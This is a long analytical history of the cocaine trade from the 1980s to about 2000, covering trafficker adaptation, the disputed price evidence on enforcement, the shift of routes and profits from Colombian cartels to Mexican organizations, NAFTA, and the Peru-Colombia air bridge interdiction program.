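Kenney attributes the trade's survival to organizational learning. A trafficking group notices that something has gone wrong, tries alternatives and keeps the one that works. The lesson lasts if it becomes a routine that other people can follow, because then the group no longer depends on whoever thought of it.

His best example comes from the memoirs of Max Mermelstein, an American who organized flights for the Medellín cartel. In 1981 American aircraft chased one of his planes for hours, and the crew threw its cocaine, worth millions of dollars, into the Gulf of Mexico. Mermelstein learned from this that cocaine floats. He tested waterproof packaging by dropping bags of flour into the sea, and then taught the packers in Colombia to wrap the cocaine in it. From then on planes dropped their loads off the Bahamas, where speedboats picked them up. The police caught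 Mermelstein in 1985, but the cartel kept using his method and other groups copied it.

Kenney argues that the fall of the cartels taught Colombian traffickers to care more about staying alive and out of prison than about profit. The survivors concluded that the big organizations had been too large and their leaders too visible. Colombia was also about to resume extradition, which made shipping cocaine to the United States more dangerous. So they kept their groups small and specialized and left the last leg of the route to others, mainly Mexican traffickers, even though this meant giving up much of the potential profit.

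The smaller trafficking groups could react faster than the cartels because news of a police raid or a useful trick passed through fewer layers of management. Their members shared what they knew by word of mouth, leaving no files like Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela's for prosecutors to find. The arrest of a leader also did less damage to the trade as a whole, because buyers could get the same service from a competitor. Many middle managers of the old organizations had stayed free, and they brought their knowledge and contacts to the smaller groups.

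The exporters who replaced the Cali cartel had a weaker position in the market. The cartel could finance large stocks, absorb the loss of planes and boats, and move its cocaine all the way to American wholesalers. The new exporters had to buy paste from many sources at the going price, had less money for bribes, and depended on other people's routes. Because they could not reach American buyers themselves, they had to accept what shippers offered, and the Mexican traffickers who controlled the border soon took advantage of this.

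The survivors probably did not choose all this, though. According to Núñez, the Norte del Valle traffickers lacked the contacts to ship their own cocaine, and a former security adviser to Samper said that the Mexicans had cut the Colombians out of the border business. Kenney describes as strategy what may have been mostly necessity. Survival can also be mistaken for learning. If police destroy the careless groups and newcomers take their place, the trade becomes more cautious even if no group learns anything.

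Kenney also notes that Colombia's cocaine production rose from 60 tonnes in 1992 to 165 in 1998. But the DEA estimated that Colombian cartels were exporting 500 to 800 tons a year in the early 1990s, so Kenney's figures probably cover only cocaine made from Colombian leaf. If so, the increase mainly reflects the spread of coca growing in Colombia and is weak evidence that the small exporters outdid the cartels.

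Kenney (2007) argued in *The Architecture of Drug Trafficking*, based on interviews with several dozen informants, that flexible networks had run the Colombian trade all along and that the American drug war rested on a mistaken belief in a few massive, price-fixing cartels. This fits poorly with his earlier description of ten hierarchical organizations at the center of the trade. Both accounts can be partly right if the core organizations were tightly run but bought many services from outsiders.

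### Whether supply fell

If dismantling either cartel had caused a lasting shortage of cocaine in the United States, the price should have gone up and stayed up. The best evidence is a DEA database called STRIDE, which contains the price, weight and purity of cocaine bought by undercover agents. A dealer short of cocaine can dilute it instead of charging more, so analysts calculate the price per pure gram. If a gram that is half cocaine sells for $50, the price is $100 per pure gram.

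This price fell to about a sixth of its earlier level between 1983 and 1990, while both cartels were flourishing. The decline stopped abruptly in 1989. The price rose sharply into 1990 and then stayed fairly stable for most of the decade, apart from brief jumps.

Crane, Rivolo and Comfort credited enforcement with keeping cocaine prices higher in *An Empirical Examination of Counterdrug Interdiction Program Effectiveness* (1997), a study that the Pentagon-funded Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) did for the Pentagon's drug policy office. They fitted a curve to the falling prices of 1983 to 1989 and extended it into the 1990s. On that curve a pure gram would have cost about $35, but it actually cost about $55. They attributed the whole difference, roughly 60 percent, to interdiction. Assuming that each 1 percent rise in price reduces consumption by 0.5 percent, they concluded that interdiction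 had cut American cocaine use by about 30 percent.

They also matched the shorter price jumps to eight major operations, mostly in cocaine-producing countries. The White House drug policy office asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the study. The council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) rejected the study's main conclusions.

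Their most damaging objection was that the curve gave no reason to think prices would otherwise have reached $35, because nobody knows why they fell so fast in the 1980s or why they stopped falling. Demand may have changed too, and American courts were sending many more people to prison for drug offenses, but the IDA researchers had assumed that none of this mattered.

The reviewers also doubted that the short jumps were real. The researchers had divided the purchases by date into batches of 100 and taken the median price of each batch. The batches mixed small retail deals with wholesale ones, which cost about a quarter as much per gram. Suppose a pure gram always costs $120 at retail and $30 wholesale. A batch with 45 retail purchases has a median of $30, and one with 55 has a median of $120, although no price has changed. Real prices are more spread out, so the effect would be smaller,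 but a shift by undercover agents toward retail purchases could still look like a shortage. The study gave no margins of error, which might have shown whether the jumps were real.

The reviewers also could not find out how the researchers had chosen the eight operations. A military historian had listed ten, and the researchers had dropped two as not major enough. If they based that judgment on later price changes, the match between operations and prices would not be evidence that the operations affected prices. The reviewers held a classified briefing in December 1998 to ask about this but did not get an answer.

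Enforcement may still have had an effect. The National Research Council suggested that the destruction of the Medellín cartel, rather than interdiction at sea and in the air, might have caused the change in 1989. The timing is plausible, because Barco's crackdown began that August and police killed Rodríguez Gacha in December. But the American government was also expanding interdiction at the time, and the two effects cannot be separated using a single price series.

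If the campaign against Medellín did reduce supply, it did so during the open war of 1989 and 1990. Escobar's death in December 1993 seems to have had little effect on prices. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported in September of that year that wholesale prices had been fairly steady for several years and were still falling after inflation. This leaves room for a shortage of a few months, but not a lasting one. By 1993 Escobar had been on the run for more than a year and Cali already had its own suppliers and customers, so there is no reason to expect that his death would have caused a lasting shortage.

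The price rose again in 1995, the year of the Cali arrests. The IDA researchers attributed the rise to Peru's new policy of shooting down planes that carried cocaine base to Colombia. The National Research Council pointed out that these flights had been declining for more than two years, and that the decline had sped up about six months before the policy began. The arrests are another possible cause, since they removed the people who coordinated a large share of exports. By 1996 the price was back to its earlier level, although the flights had not recovered by the middle of that year.

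The IDA researchers suggested that traffickers had adapted after about a year, or that the price fell because the Cali leaders were gone. The second explanation is plausible because many small exporters competing for customers might charge less than a few big ones. But if the arrests can explain both a rise and a fall in price, the price data cannot show what effect the arrests had.

Cocaine prices limit how large any lasting effect on supply could have been. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces consumption by 0.5 percent, a 10 percent loss of supply should raise the price by about 20 percent. Officials often credited the Cali cartel with 80 percent of the world's cocaine trade. Even if its real share was half that, losing it for good should have raised the price by about 80 percent, unless demand had collapsed at the same time. The rise in 1995 was much smaller and did not last, so other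 traffickers must have replaced nearly all of the lost supply, probably within about a year.

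## How the route, and then the profits, moved to Mexico

Large amounts of cocaine were already crossing Mexico by 1987, when the two big Colombian cartels were flourishing, so the cartels' fall alone does not explain the rise of the Mexican traffickers. The Mexicans were still junior partners for several years after 1987 and gained market power later.

### Closing the Florida route

In the early 1980s, most of the cocaine travelled on private planes, which flew to Florida so freely that some landed at municipal airports. The route was short, but it ran over open sea, where nothing blocked radar and a pilot in trouble had few places to land. Robert Bonner, who was the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles before he headed the DEA, called it a "natural ocean chokepoint".

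From 1982 the American government tried to close this route. Vice President George H. W. Bush headed a task force for South Florida with more than 2,000 agents, according to Gootenberg's *Cocaine's Long March North, 1900–2010* (2012). The Customs Service fitted two executive jets with radar and moored a radar balloon, nicknamed "Fat Albert", near Key West. The balloon's height mattered because smugglers fly low, and the curve of the earth hides a plane just above the water from a radar on a 30-meter tower once the plane is about 20 kilometers away. A radar at 3,000 meters could track the same plane out to nearly 200 kilometers.

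The Los Angeles Times' *The Mexico Connection* described in April 1989 how smugglers had responded. In 1983 and 1984 they began flying to airstrips in the Bahamas and moving the cocaine to speedboats for the last stretch, which was only 49 miles from Bimini. In 1986 the Bahamian government, weakened by corruption charges that reached the prime minister, let American agencies pursue smugglers from bases on its islands. The Americans then launched another balloon on Grand Bahama. Smugglers switched to more remote islands and to Haiti, dropped loads to ships at sea, and hid cocaine in freight. DEA agents found almost 9,000 pounds inside hollowed-out cedar boards from Brazil.

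Other smugglers went west. Planes that had once flown to the Bahamas landed on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, where crews loaded the cocaine onto trucks. More often, Mexican officials said, pilots followed Mexico's Gulf or Pacific coast, about ten miles offshore, and then turned inland to dirt airstrips in the northern states. Sometimes two planes flew so close together that they showed up as one blip on radar. One then landed legally while the other delivered the cocaine.

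In December 1987, six years before Escobar died, the DEA estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the cocaine entering the United States came through Mexico, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cocaine Floods Southland via Colombia-Mexico Link*. A spokesman said the amount had been minimal a couple of years earlier. Colombia had extradited Carlos Lehder by then, but its main crackdown on the Medellín cartel was almost two years away.

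The DEA's estimate was rough. Agents seized 52,800 pounds of cocaine in Florida in 1987, six times as much as the DEA seized in the Los Angeles region. In 1989 American officials thought as much as a third of the cocaine was coming through Mexico, while Mexican officials said 15 percent. The Los Angeles Times put the 1985 share at 1 or 2 percent, so even by the Mexican figure it had grown at least sevenfold.

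Mexico's share could have grown even if no less cocaine came through Florida, because the whole trade was expanding. Suppose that American imports doubled from 100 tonnes to 200 while Mexico's share rose from 2 to 35 percent. The amount arriving by other routes would then have risen from 98 tonnes to 130. In that case interdiction would have diverted much of the trade's growth to Mexico without shrinking the older routes.

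### The Guadalajara traffickers

Mexican smugglers supplied most of the marijuana in the United States from the 1930s to the early 1960s. After Turkey banned opium production under American pressure in the early 1970s, the smugglers took over most of the heroin market too. By 1975 they supplied 70 to 80 percent of heroin imports, according to *Quest for Integrity*, a RAND study of Mexican drug control (Reuter and Ronfeldt 1992). The Mexican government then sprayed the poppy fields from the air, and annual heroin exports fell from 6.5 tons to just over one ton by 1979. But the smugglers still had their routes and the officials they had bribed, and could use both to move cocaine.

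The strongest group operated from Guadalajara. Its leaders, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, Rafael Caro Quintero and Ernesto Fonseca Carrillo, had learned from an older generation of smugglers (Marcy, *Narcostates*, 2023). Juan Ramón Matta Ballesteros, a Honduran who worked with them from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, was one of the first to bring cocaine through Mexico.

At first the Mexican groups kept the Colombians out of their territory. They insisted on collecting the cocaine in South America themselves and delivering it to buyers at the American border. This changed in 1985, after traffickers kidnapped, tortured and murdered Enrique Camarena, a DEA agent in Guadalajara. A DEA source told the Los Angeles Times that they killed him because his investigations were costing them millions in cocaine just as they planned to expand. Mexico jailed Caro Quintero and Fonseca, and Félix Gallardo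 went into hiding.

The Colombians took advantage of these arrests and began flying cocaine into Mexico in their own planes. By April 1989 they controlled two-thirds of the cocaine traffic through the country. Félix Gallardo kept the trade to the American West Coast, an estimated four tons a month. If a third of the cocaine entering the United States crossed Mexico and Mexican traffickers controlled a third of that, they handled about a ninth of the total. So while the route was moving to Mexico, Mexican traffickers were losing their share of the traffic to the Colombians.

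Police arrested Félix Gallardo that April. His lieutenants then divided up the organization, according to Marcy. But in *NAFTA and drug-related violence in Mexico*, Hidalgo, Hornung and Selaya (2025) write that he had already split his territory in 1987 into separate trafficking corridors, or "plazas", each under a drug lord who was loyal to him but worked independently. Either way, by the early 1990s several rival organizations controlled the approaches to the border. The Gulf organization had developed separately from older smuggling networks around Matamoros, near the eastern end of the border.

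| Organization | Leader in the early 1990s | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Tijuana | Benjamín Arellano Félix, with his brothers | Still free in 1997 |
| Juárez | Amado Carrillo Fuentes | Died during plastic surgery in 1997 |
| Sinaloa | Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán | Police arrested him in 1993; he escaped in 2001 |
| Sonora | Miguel Caro Quintero, Rafael's brother | Police arrested him in 1992, but a judge dismissed the charges |
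| Gulf | Juan García Ábrego | Police arrested him in January 1996, and Mexico sent him to the United States |

Most of these groups survived the loss of a leader. While Guzmán was in prison, his brother Arturo took over. The Gulf organization recovered after García Ábrego's arrest and recruited members of a military antidrug unit, who became known as the Zetas.

### From a tenth of the load to half

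In 1987 John Hensley, a Customs Service official, thought Mexican traffickers charged the Colombians about 10 percent of the volume. In return they usually stored the cocaine and guaranteed its safety, while the Colombians moved it through Mexico and over the border themselves. Gootenberg gives the early fee as $1,000 to $2,000 a kilogram. This is roughly consistent with Hensley's figure, since 10 percent of the $15,000 wholesale price Gootenberg gives for South Florida by the end of the decade is $1,500.

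By the mid-1990s the transporters were paid in cocaine, taking up to half of each load. DEA head Constantine told Congress in *National Drug Control Strategy and Drug Interdiction* (1996) that they used to accept cash but had begun to demand cocaine over the previous several years.

A load of 1,000 kilograms is worth $15 million at $15,000 a kilogram. A transporter who charges 10 percent earns $1.5 million, while one who keeps half the cocaine can sell it for $7.5 million, five times as much. At the 1992 import price of $23,000, the amounts would be $2.3 million and $11.5 million, which is the same ratio. Some of the increase paid for extra work, because the transporters now carried the cocaine over the border themselves.

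The half share cost the Colombian exporters less than it brought the transporters, and falling cocaine prices in Colombia had made this payment in kind affordable. Under the old arrangement, an exporter who wanted 1,000 kilograms of his own in the United States bought that amount in Colombia and paid $1 million to $2 million in fees. Under the new one, he bought 2,000 kilograms, gave half to the transporters and paid no fee. The extra 1,000 kilograms cost him $1.05 million at the 1992 export price of $1,050 per kilogram, about the same as the lowest fee. At the 1985 price of $6,250, they would have cost $6.25 million.

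This calculation assumes that the exporter could find enough money and cocaine to double his shipments, which was easier for the Cali cartel than for the small firms that replaced it. It also leaves out the competition he later faced, since Mexican traffickers now had a kilogram of their own to sell in the United States for every kilogram he sold there.

Payment in cocaine also removed the need to collect debts and move large amounts of cash. In 1989 police found 21 tonnes of cocaine in a warehouse in Sylmar, Los Angeles. According to *Mexico and the Southwest Border Initiative* (Constantine, 1997), Mexican transporters had brought it over the border in small loads and were holding it until the Medellín and Cali cartels paid the transport fees. If the transporters had been paid in cocaine, they would not have had to wait for the money. A transporter who owns half the load also has a strong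 reason to avoid losing it to the police.

Transporters in the Sylmar case were still waiting for cash fees in 1989. Hidalgo and colleagues, following a 1998 book, date the half share to the early 1980s, but the Sylmar case and Hensley's estimate of 10 percent in 1987 make that unlikely. DEA's *The Evolution of the Drug Threat* (2002) dates payment in kind to the mid-1990s. The Mexican share therefore probably rose mainly between 1989 and 1995.

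Constantine (1995), in *International Drug Trafficking Organizations in Mexico*, credited García Ábrego with pioneering these deals. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in his appeal, *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Juan Garcia Abrego, Defendant-appellant* (1998), he began demanding 40 to 50 percent of Colombian loads for the "privilege" of moving them through the Matamoros area, so the payment was at least partly a toll for using his territory. He was free to demand this after Mexican police arrested an adversary he had been planning to deal with himself.

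García Ábrego's control of Matamoros also let him decide which Colombian cartel other traffickers bought from. Cali gained a customer when his men told one group that it now belonged to his organization and could no longer buy from the Medellín cartel, because the organization dealt only with Cali.

### From transporter to wholesaler

A transporter paid with 500 kilograms of cocaine instead of cash has to find buyers, store the drug and collect from people who may not pay. The Mexican groups already had contacts in the United States from selling heroin and marijuana, so they could start selling cocaine near the border and then expand. The DEA considers payment in cocaine the step that firmly established them as wholesalers.

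Wholesaling gave the Mexican traffickers access to the part of the business with most of the money. United Nations estimates for 2008, cited by Hidalgo and colleagues, put gross profits in the American cocaine market at $35 billion. Traffickers who moved cocaine over the southern border received about 8 percent of that, while wholesalers and mid-level dealers in the United States received 85 percent. Gootenberg estimates that selling cocaine on their own account multiplied the Mexican traffickers' profits five- to tenfold. The increase from $1.5 million to $7.5 million in the example above is at the bottom of that range.

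The Colombians helped to create these competitors. According to Constantine, the Cali cartel chose to hand over transport because it was the riskiest part of the business and because the cartel could move larger loads with Mexican help. He told the Senate that payment in cocaine could be "the undoing of the Cali mafia", and that the Mexican groups might equal or surpass the cartel in a few years. Their sales networks already reached as far as New York when he testified.

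He said this on 8 August 1995, two days after police captured Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela. The Mexican groups could not have built those networks in the two months since the first Cali arrest. The arrests probably sped up a change already under way, because the Mexicans now dealt with smaller and weaker exporters.

Amado Carrillo Fuentes was well placed to profit from this. He ran the Juárez organization and had been Miguel's chief transporter, flying cocaine from Colombia in Boeing 727s that could each carry several tons. These flights earned him the nickname "Lord of the Skies". With Miguel in prison, he still had the planes, the border crossings and his own contacts in Colombia, including the Ochoa brothers in Medellín. By March 1997 Constantine was describing him as the most powerful trafficker in Mexico. Carrillo Fuentes was trying to take control of the whole northern border and enter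 the cocaine market on the American East Coast, which Colombians had long dominated.

Constantine told the Senate that month that the Mexican groups had overtaken the Colombians as the main law enforcement threat to the United States. Six months earlier he had said that Colombian organizations controlled 80 percent of the world's cocaine. Both statements could be true, since Colombians still refined and exported most of the drug. But he was asking for support for a new campaign on the Mexican border, which gave him a reason to stress the danger there.

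In 1997 the DEA had new evidence that Mexican traffickers were buying directly in Peru and Bolivia, without Colombian middlemen. But the Colombians kept a large part of the American wholesale business for years. In 2002 the DEA reported that they still controlled it in New York, Boston, Philadelphia, Newark and Miami, while Mexican groups distributed cocaine by the ton in cities such as Los Angeles, Houston, Dallas, Denver and Chicago. By 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Latin America and the Caribbean*, the Justice Department considered Mexican organizations and their affiliates dominant in the wholesale supply of most illegal drugs in the United States.

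### Which causes fit the dates

Estimates of Mexico's share make it possible to check whether each proposed cause came early enough.

| Date | Share of American cocaine imports | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 1985 | 1–2% through Mexico | Los Angeles Times |
| December 1987 | 30–40% through Mexico | DEA, in the Los Angeles Times |
| 1989 | 15% (Mexican officials) or up to a third (American officials) | Los Angeles Times |
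| 1992 | Half through Mexico | State Department, in Gootenberg |
| 1995 | 70–75% through Mexico | Hidalgo and colleagues; Constantine |
| Late 1990s | 75–85% through Mexico | Gootenberg |
| 2002 | 72% through Central America and Mexico; over 60% over the southwest border | DEA |
| 2008 | Two-thirds through Central America into Mexico | Marcy |
| About 2010 | 90% through Mexico | United Nations, in Gootenberg |

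The figures do not all measure the same thing. The 2008 figure, for example, leaves out cocaine that went straight from South America to Mexico. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that such estimates rely heavily on seizures, which partly reflect where agents are looking, and that federal agencies sent more agents to Southern California in 1987. But the rise is too large, and too many officials described it at the time, for these problems to explain all of it.

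**Caribbean interdiction** best explains the first part of the rise, because it came just before the increase began. Smugglers also responded as one would expect, first changing their habits within the Caribbean and then moving west. Bonner observed that the Mexican route was thousands of miles longer and far more expensive, so the Colombians needed a strong reason to use it. Reuter and Ronfeldt, whose work generally casts doubt on the value of interdiction, also thought that it had made Mexico a major transit country. Pressure in Florida continued to matter. According to Gootenberg, the 1992 arrest of Harold Ackerman, an important courier for the Cali cartel, exposed the cartel's networks in Florida and pushed it further toward Panama, Central America and Mexico.

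In the late 1980s the Colombians used the new route while paying Mexican traffickers little or avoiding them altogether, so interdiction does not explain why the Mexicans later took half the load.

Geography helps explain why the cocaine went to Mexico, but it cannot explain the timing because it did not change in the 1980s. Reuter and Ronfeldt compare Mexico with Canada, which also has a long border with the United States but sends it few drugs. Canada is wealthy, has no drug-producing neighbors and has no tradition of growing drugs. Mexico was poorer, lay between the United States and the cocaine producers, and had many airstrips close to the border.

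A trafficker who controlled a border crossing also had strong bargaining power, because an exporter with a ton of cocaine in northern Mexico had few other ways to get it across. Prices from 2016, which Hidalgo and colleagues take from a private intelligence analyst, give an idea of what a crossing was worth. A kilogram cost $16,000 in northern Mexico and $24,000 to $27,000 in American wholesale markets. That last step added about as much to the price as the journey from a Colombian port to northern Mexico.

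Mexican officials were also protecting smugglers long before the cocaine boom. According to Gootenberg, local commanders and politicians in the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ruled Mexico for about 70 years, reached understandings with smugglers from the 1940s onward. The officials took a share of the profits and set limits on the smugglers' violence. A federal police commander helped found the Juárez organization. In 1989 the authorities arrested six law enforcement officials, including the head of drug investigations in Sinaloa, for helping Félix Gallardo.

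By 1997 the Arellano Félix brothers were reportedly paying $1 million a week in bribes, and Mexico's drug enforcement chief, General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, was accused of ties to Carrillo Fuentes. A Colombian exporter could bring his own planes and pilots to Mexico, but it was harder for an outsider to get lasting protection from officials. This advantage probably helped Mexican traffickers charge more, although the Colombians had controlled two-thirds of the traffic in 1989 without controlling the border.

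The fall of the Colombian cartels came too late to explain the route's first move to Mexico, whose share rose from almost nothing to about a third before 1990. *Transnational Organized Crime in Central America and the Caribbean*, a report by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), attributes the increase in cocaine crossing the land border to the Mexicans gradually taking over most of the trafficking chain as the Colombians weakened in the 1990s. This may be right about the later growth of Mexico's share, but it doesn't explain the earlier rise.

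The fall of the cartels is a more plausible cause of the shift in market power than of the shift in route. Medellín was at war with the Colombian state between 1989 and 1993, while the fee charged by Mexican traffickers was rising, and traffickers on the run are in a weak position to bargain. But Cali accepted the same terms in those years, when it was at its strongest. After Cali's leaders went to prison in 1995, the weakness of the new exporters probably helped the Mexican traffickers keep and extend their gains.

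### What NAFTA changed

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in January 1994 and removed most barriers to trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The number of loaded trucks crossing the border from Mexico rose from 1.9 million in 1993 to 3.5 million in 1996, while inspections became less frequent. This made it easier to hide cocaine in legal cargo. But half of American cocaine imports already came through Mexico in 1992, so NAFTA could only have added to a shift that was well under way.

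Hidalgo and colleagues looked for NAFTA's effect in homicide figures. Traffickers cannot go to court over territory, so if NAFTA made a smuggling corridor more valuable, they should have fought harder for it. Nobody has a map of the routes traffickers used in the early 1990s, so the researchers predicted them. They started from 76 municipalities where the authorities had seized cocaine or destroyed large amounts of marijuana and opium poppy between 1990 and 1993, and calculated the shortest path by road from each one to the nearest of 22 border crossings.

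They counted homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for drug-related killings, and compared how these changed after 1994 in municipalities on and off the predicted routes. The rate rose by 2.1 per 100,000 inhabitants more on the routes than elsewhere, which was 26 percent of the pre-NAFTA average of 8.2. The rise appeared on routes to crossings with a lot of legal trade, and was close to zero on routes that led only to crossings with less.

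The comparison is valid only if the two groups of municipalities would have followed the same trend without NAFTA, and before 1994 they did. The researchers also found no comparable rise in suicides, traffic deaths or killings of women and older people. They found no effect on violence along false routes drawn from maize-growing areas, which suffered from American competition after 1994. These checks make it less likely that Mexico's economic troubles caused the result.

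The study gives good evidence that NAFTA made certain corridors more valuable to traffickers, but it does not measure cocaine or profits, and it does not establish that Mexico's share of the trade rose because of the agreement. American cocaine use was stable or falling slightly in the 1990s and prices mostly fell, so any extra profit probably came from cheaper smuggling. The agreement may also have moved violence toward the routes without increasing it overall. The national homicide rate for young men was lower in 1999 than in 1993.

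### Did American pressure drive the trade north?

Gootenberg sees the move to Mexico as the latest of several shifts in the cocaine trade since the 1940s. Peru made cocaine legally until its military government, encouraged by the United States, outlawed the industry late in that decade. Smugglers then spread through South America, and by the late 1960s most of the long-distance trade ran through Chile. General Augusto Pinochet seized power there in September 1973 and, to please Washington, jailed or expelled the main traffickers. Colombians who had been carrying small amounts for the Chileans took over the business. In the 1980s and 1990s, American pressure in Florida and on the Colombian cartels pushed the trade to Mexico.

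He argues that each crackdown left the trade larger, more violent and closer to the United States. He calls this "blowback", a term for the unintended harm a government later suffers from its own foreign operations. His claim is stronger than the balloon effect, which does not require the whole trade to grow.

The argument fits the timing of each move. Pinochet removed a group of leading traffickers at once, and the center of the trade shifted to Colombia soon afterward. Interdiction around Florida likewise came just before the rise of the Mexican route. It is less clear that these moves required American pressure. Chile was an odd base for supplying the United States, because cocaine from Peru and Bolivia had to travel south before it could go north. Colombia was closer to both Peru and Florida, and its traffickers could draw on marijuana smuggling routes and Colombian communities in Miami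 and New York. As American demand grew, the Colombians might have overtaken the Chileans anyway, though probably later.

Gootenberg's history also includes an important displacement that American drug policy did not cause. Havana was a center of the cocaine trade in the 1950s, until Fidel Castro's revolutionary government, soon an enemy of the United States, drove the traffickers out in 1959. They took their skills to South America, Mexico and Miami.

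He is least convincing on the growth of the trade. He writes that farmers doubled the amount of coca between 1982 and 1986 partly to insure against seizures. But replacing the fifth of shipments lost in 1985 took only 25 percent more cocaine. Seizures can therefore explain at most a quarter of the increase, and growing demand is a more likely reason for most of the rest.

Events inside Mexico are also evidence against the idea that pressure simply pushes the trade elsewhere. The United States pressed Mexico hard after Camarena's murder in 1985, and Mexico jailed all three leaders of the Guadalajara organization within about four years. The crackdown shifted control of the traffic, first toward the Colombians and then to Félix Gallardo's heirs, but it did not drive the cocaine out of Mexico, whose share grew from about a third in 1989 to half in 1992. Smugglers had been able to replace the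 Florida route with a good alternative, but no other route was as good as a 2,000-mile land border with their largest market.

In 2012, with Mexico several years into a violent campaign against its traffickers, Gootenberg wrote that the conflict pointed to the trade moving again. In 2025, Hidalgo and colleagues still put Mexico's share of the cocaine entering the United States at 90 percent.

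## Plan Colombia and the movement of coca growing

While cocaine routes and profits were moving to Mexico, coca growing was moving into Colombia. In 1990 Peru had more than half of the land under coca. Ten years later Colombia had almost three-quarters of it, and the total had hardly changed. The United Nations estimates, in hectares, are:

| Country | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 121,300 | 43,400 |
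| Bolivia | 50,300 | 14,600 |
| Colombia | 40,100 | 163,300 |
| Total | 211,700 | 221,300 |

Peru and Bolivia together lost 113,600 hectares of coca, and Colombia gained 123,200. *Los efectos globo en los cultivos de coca en la Región Andina* (Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, 2016) treats these UN figures as evidence of the balloon effect, but similar totals do not prove that the losses in Peru and Bolivia caused the gain in Colombia.

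Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, followed the shift in coca growing through the American government's annual estimates, which differ somewhat from the UN's.

| Year | Peru (hectares) | Colombia (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | – | 37,100 |
| 1993 | – | 39,700 |
| 1994 | – | 44,700 |
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 |
| 1996 | 94,400 | 57,200 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 |
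| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 |

The area planted with coca in Colombia was already growing by about 11 percent a year between 1992 and 1995. At that rate it would have reached roughly 86,000 hectares in 2000. It reached 50,000 hectares more, while Peru lost 81,000. The usual explanation for the faster growth in Colombia after 1995 is an American campaign against planes flying between the two countries.

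### The Air Bridge Denial Program

In the late 1980s, two to five small planes a day landed on hidden airstrips in Peru, sometimes for only ten minutes, and each flew back to Colombia with 800 to 2,500 pounds of coca paste. The traffickers paid the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, $3,000 to $8,000 per load, and paid the Peruvian security forces a similar amount.

The Air Bridge Denial Program, which ran from the late 1980s to 2001, was an American attempt to stop flights carrying raw material from Peru and Bolivia to Colombian cocaine laboratories. Planners expected that if Colombian buyers could not reach Peru and Bolivia, the price of coca leaf there would collapse and farmers would give up the crop. The laboratories would then run short, and cocaine would become scarcer and more expensive in the United States. American radar stations and surveillance aircraft looked for suspicious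 planes and passed their positions to the Andean air forces, which ordered the planes to land and, where the government allowed it, shot down those that ignored the warnings.

Until 1995 the United States ran the program intermittently. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru gave himself near-dictatorial powers, and later that month his air force fired on an American surveillance plane and killed a crewman. Washington suspended its surveillance flights over Peru until September. By the middle of 1992 about 20 planes a day were flying drugs to Colombia. In May 1994 the Clinton administration stopped sharing intelligence with Colombia, which had just announced that it would shoot down smugglers' planes. American personnel might have been liable if the Colombians hit a plane not involved in smuggling. That December the administration announced that its officials would be exempt from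 such claims under certain conditions, and large-scale interdiction resumed in 1995.

Prices in Peru reacted quickly. Between January and September 1995, a kilogram of coca leaf in the Upper Huallaga Valley, the main growing area, fell from $3 to $0.40, and a kilogram of coca paste fell from $850 to $100. The fee pilots asked to fly a load across the border rose from about $30,000 in 1994 to around $180,000 in 1997.

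Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose earlier study of cocaine prices the National Research Council had rejected, calculated the risk that might have frightened pilots. Before 1995, three operations had rarely stopped more than 2.5 percent of known flights. From March to November 1995, the Peruvians stopped about 13 percent. A pilot who faces a 12 percent risk on each flight has a 46 percent chance (0.88⁶) of getting through six flights. These percentages are uncertain because nobody knew how many planes were flying. Counts of planes shot down also varied. At a congressional hearing in 1994, estimates for Peru ranged from 0 to 31. In early 1996 the American military claimed 27 planes for one operation, and three months later the secretary of defense said 12.

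The pilots' fees are better evidence because they show how risky people in the business thought the flights were. So does the reported sharp rise in smuggling flights in late 1995, when Peru stopped shooting at planes for more than a month.

These fees also explain how the program could move coca fields without making cocaine scarce in American cities. An extra $150,000 per flight, on a load of 800 to 2,500 pounds, adds between $130 and $410 to the cost of each kilogram of paste. Since a kilogram of cocaine takes 2.5 kilograms of paste, its cost rises by roughly $330 to $1,030. Cocaine leaving Colombia sold for only $1,050 a kilogram in 1992, so the higher fee gave Colombian refiners a strong reason to buy from nearby farmers. But it added at most about half a percent to the $188,000 a kilogram that American users paid when buying by the gram.

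The program ended after the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying an American missionary family in April 2001, killing the mother and her infant daughter. A surveillance crew working for the CIA had helped track the plane.

### Why the coca moved

Friesendorf explains the shift by three conditions: the United States applied pressure selectively, the cocaine industry was decentralized, and the Andean states were weak.

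American agencies often worked in one area with little regard for what was happening in others. Asked in 1988 about her department's strategy for the Andes, a senior State Department official answered, "We have no strategy; we just operate!" Until the mid-1990s the agencies concentrated on the Upper Huallaga and left coca in other parts of Peru largely alone, and DEA agents in Bolivia sometimes did not hear about operations in other countries.

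Many separate groups grew, bought and flew the drug, so no single loss could stop them all, and each could look for its own way around the patrols. Pilots flew at night, bought faster planes or detoured through Brazil. Colombian traffickers paid or threatened peasants in Colombia to plant coca. In Peru and Bolivia, local traffickers began to make finished cocaine themselves. Finished cocaine made up 9 percent of the coca products that Bolivian authorities seized in 1994 and 61 percent in 1995. The jump is so large that some of it probably reflects changes in what the police were looking for.

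Weak government made it easier for the trade to move. Peru had almost 400 airports in the early 1990s, and 80 of them were outside government control. Colombian air controllers sold traffickers information about interdiction flights. In Colombia's coca regions, the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, taxed the fields and shot at the planes spraying them.

Of the three conditions, selective pressure fits worst, as Friesendorf partly concedes. Colombia's coca spread fastest in the same years that the country was carrying out an unprecedented spraying campaign. Peru and Colombia differed in the kind of pressure on coca growing. Interdiction in Peru kept buyers away, so farmers could not sell their leaf. Spraying in Colombia killed plants but did not keep buyers away, so farmers who replanted could still sell their next crop.

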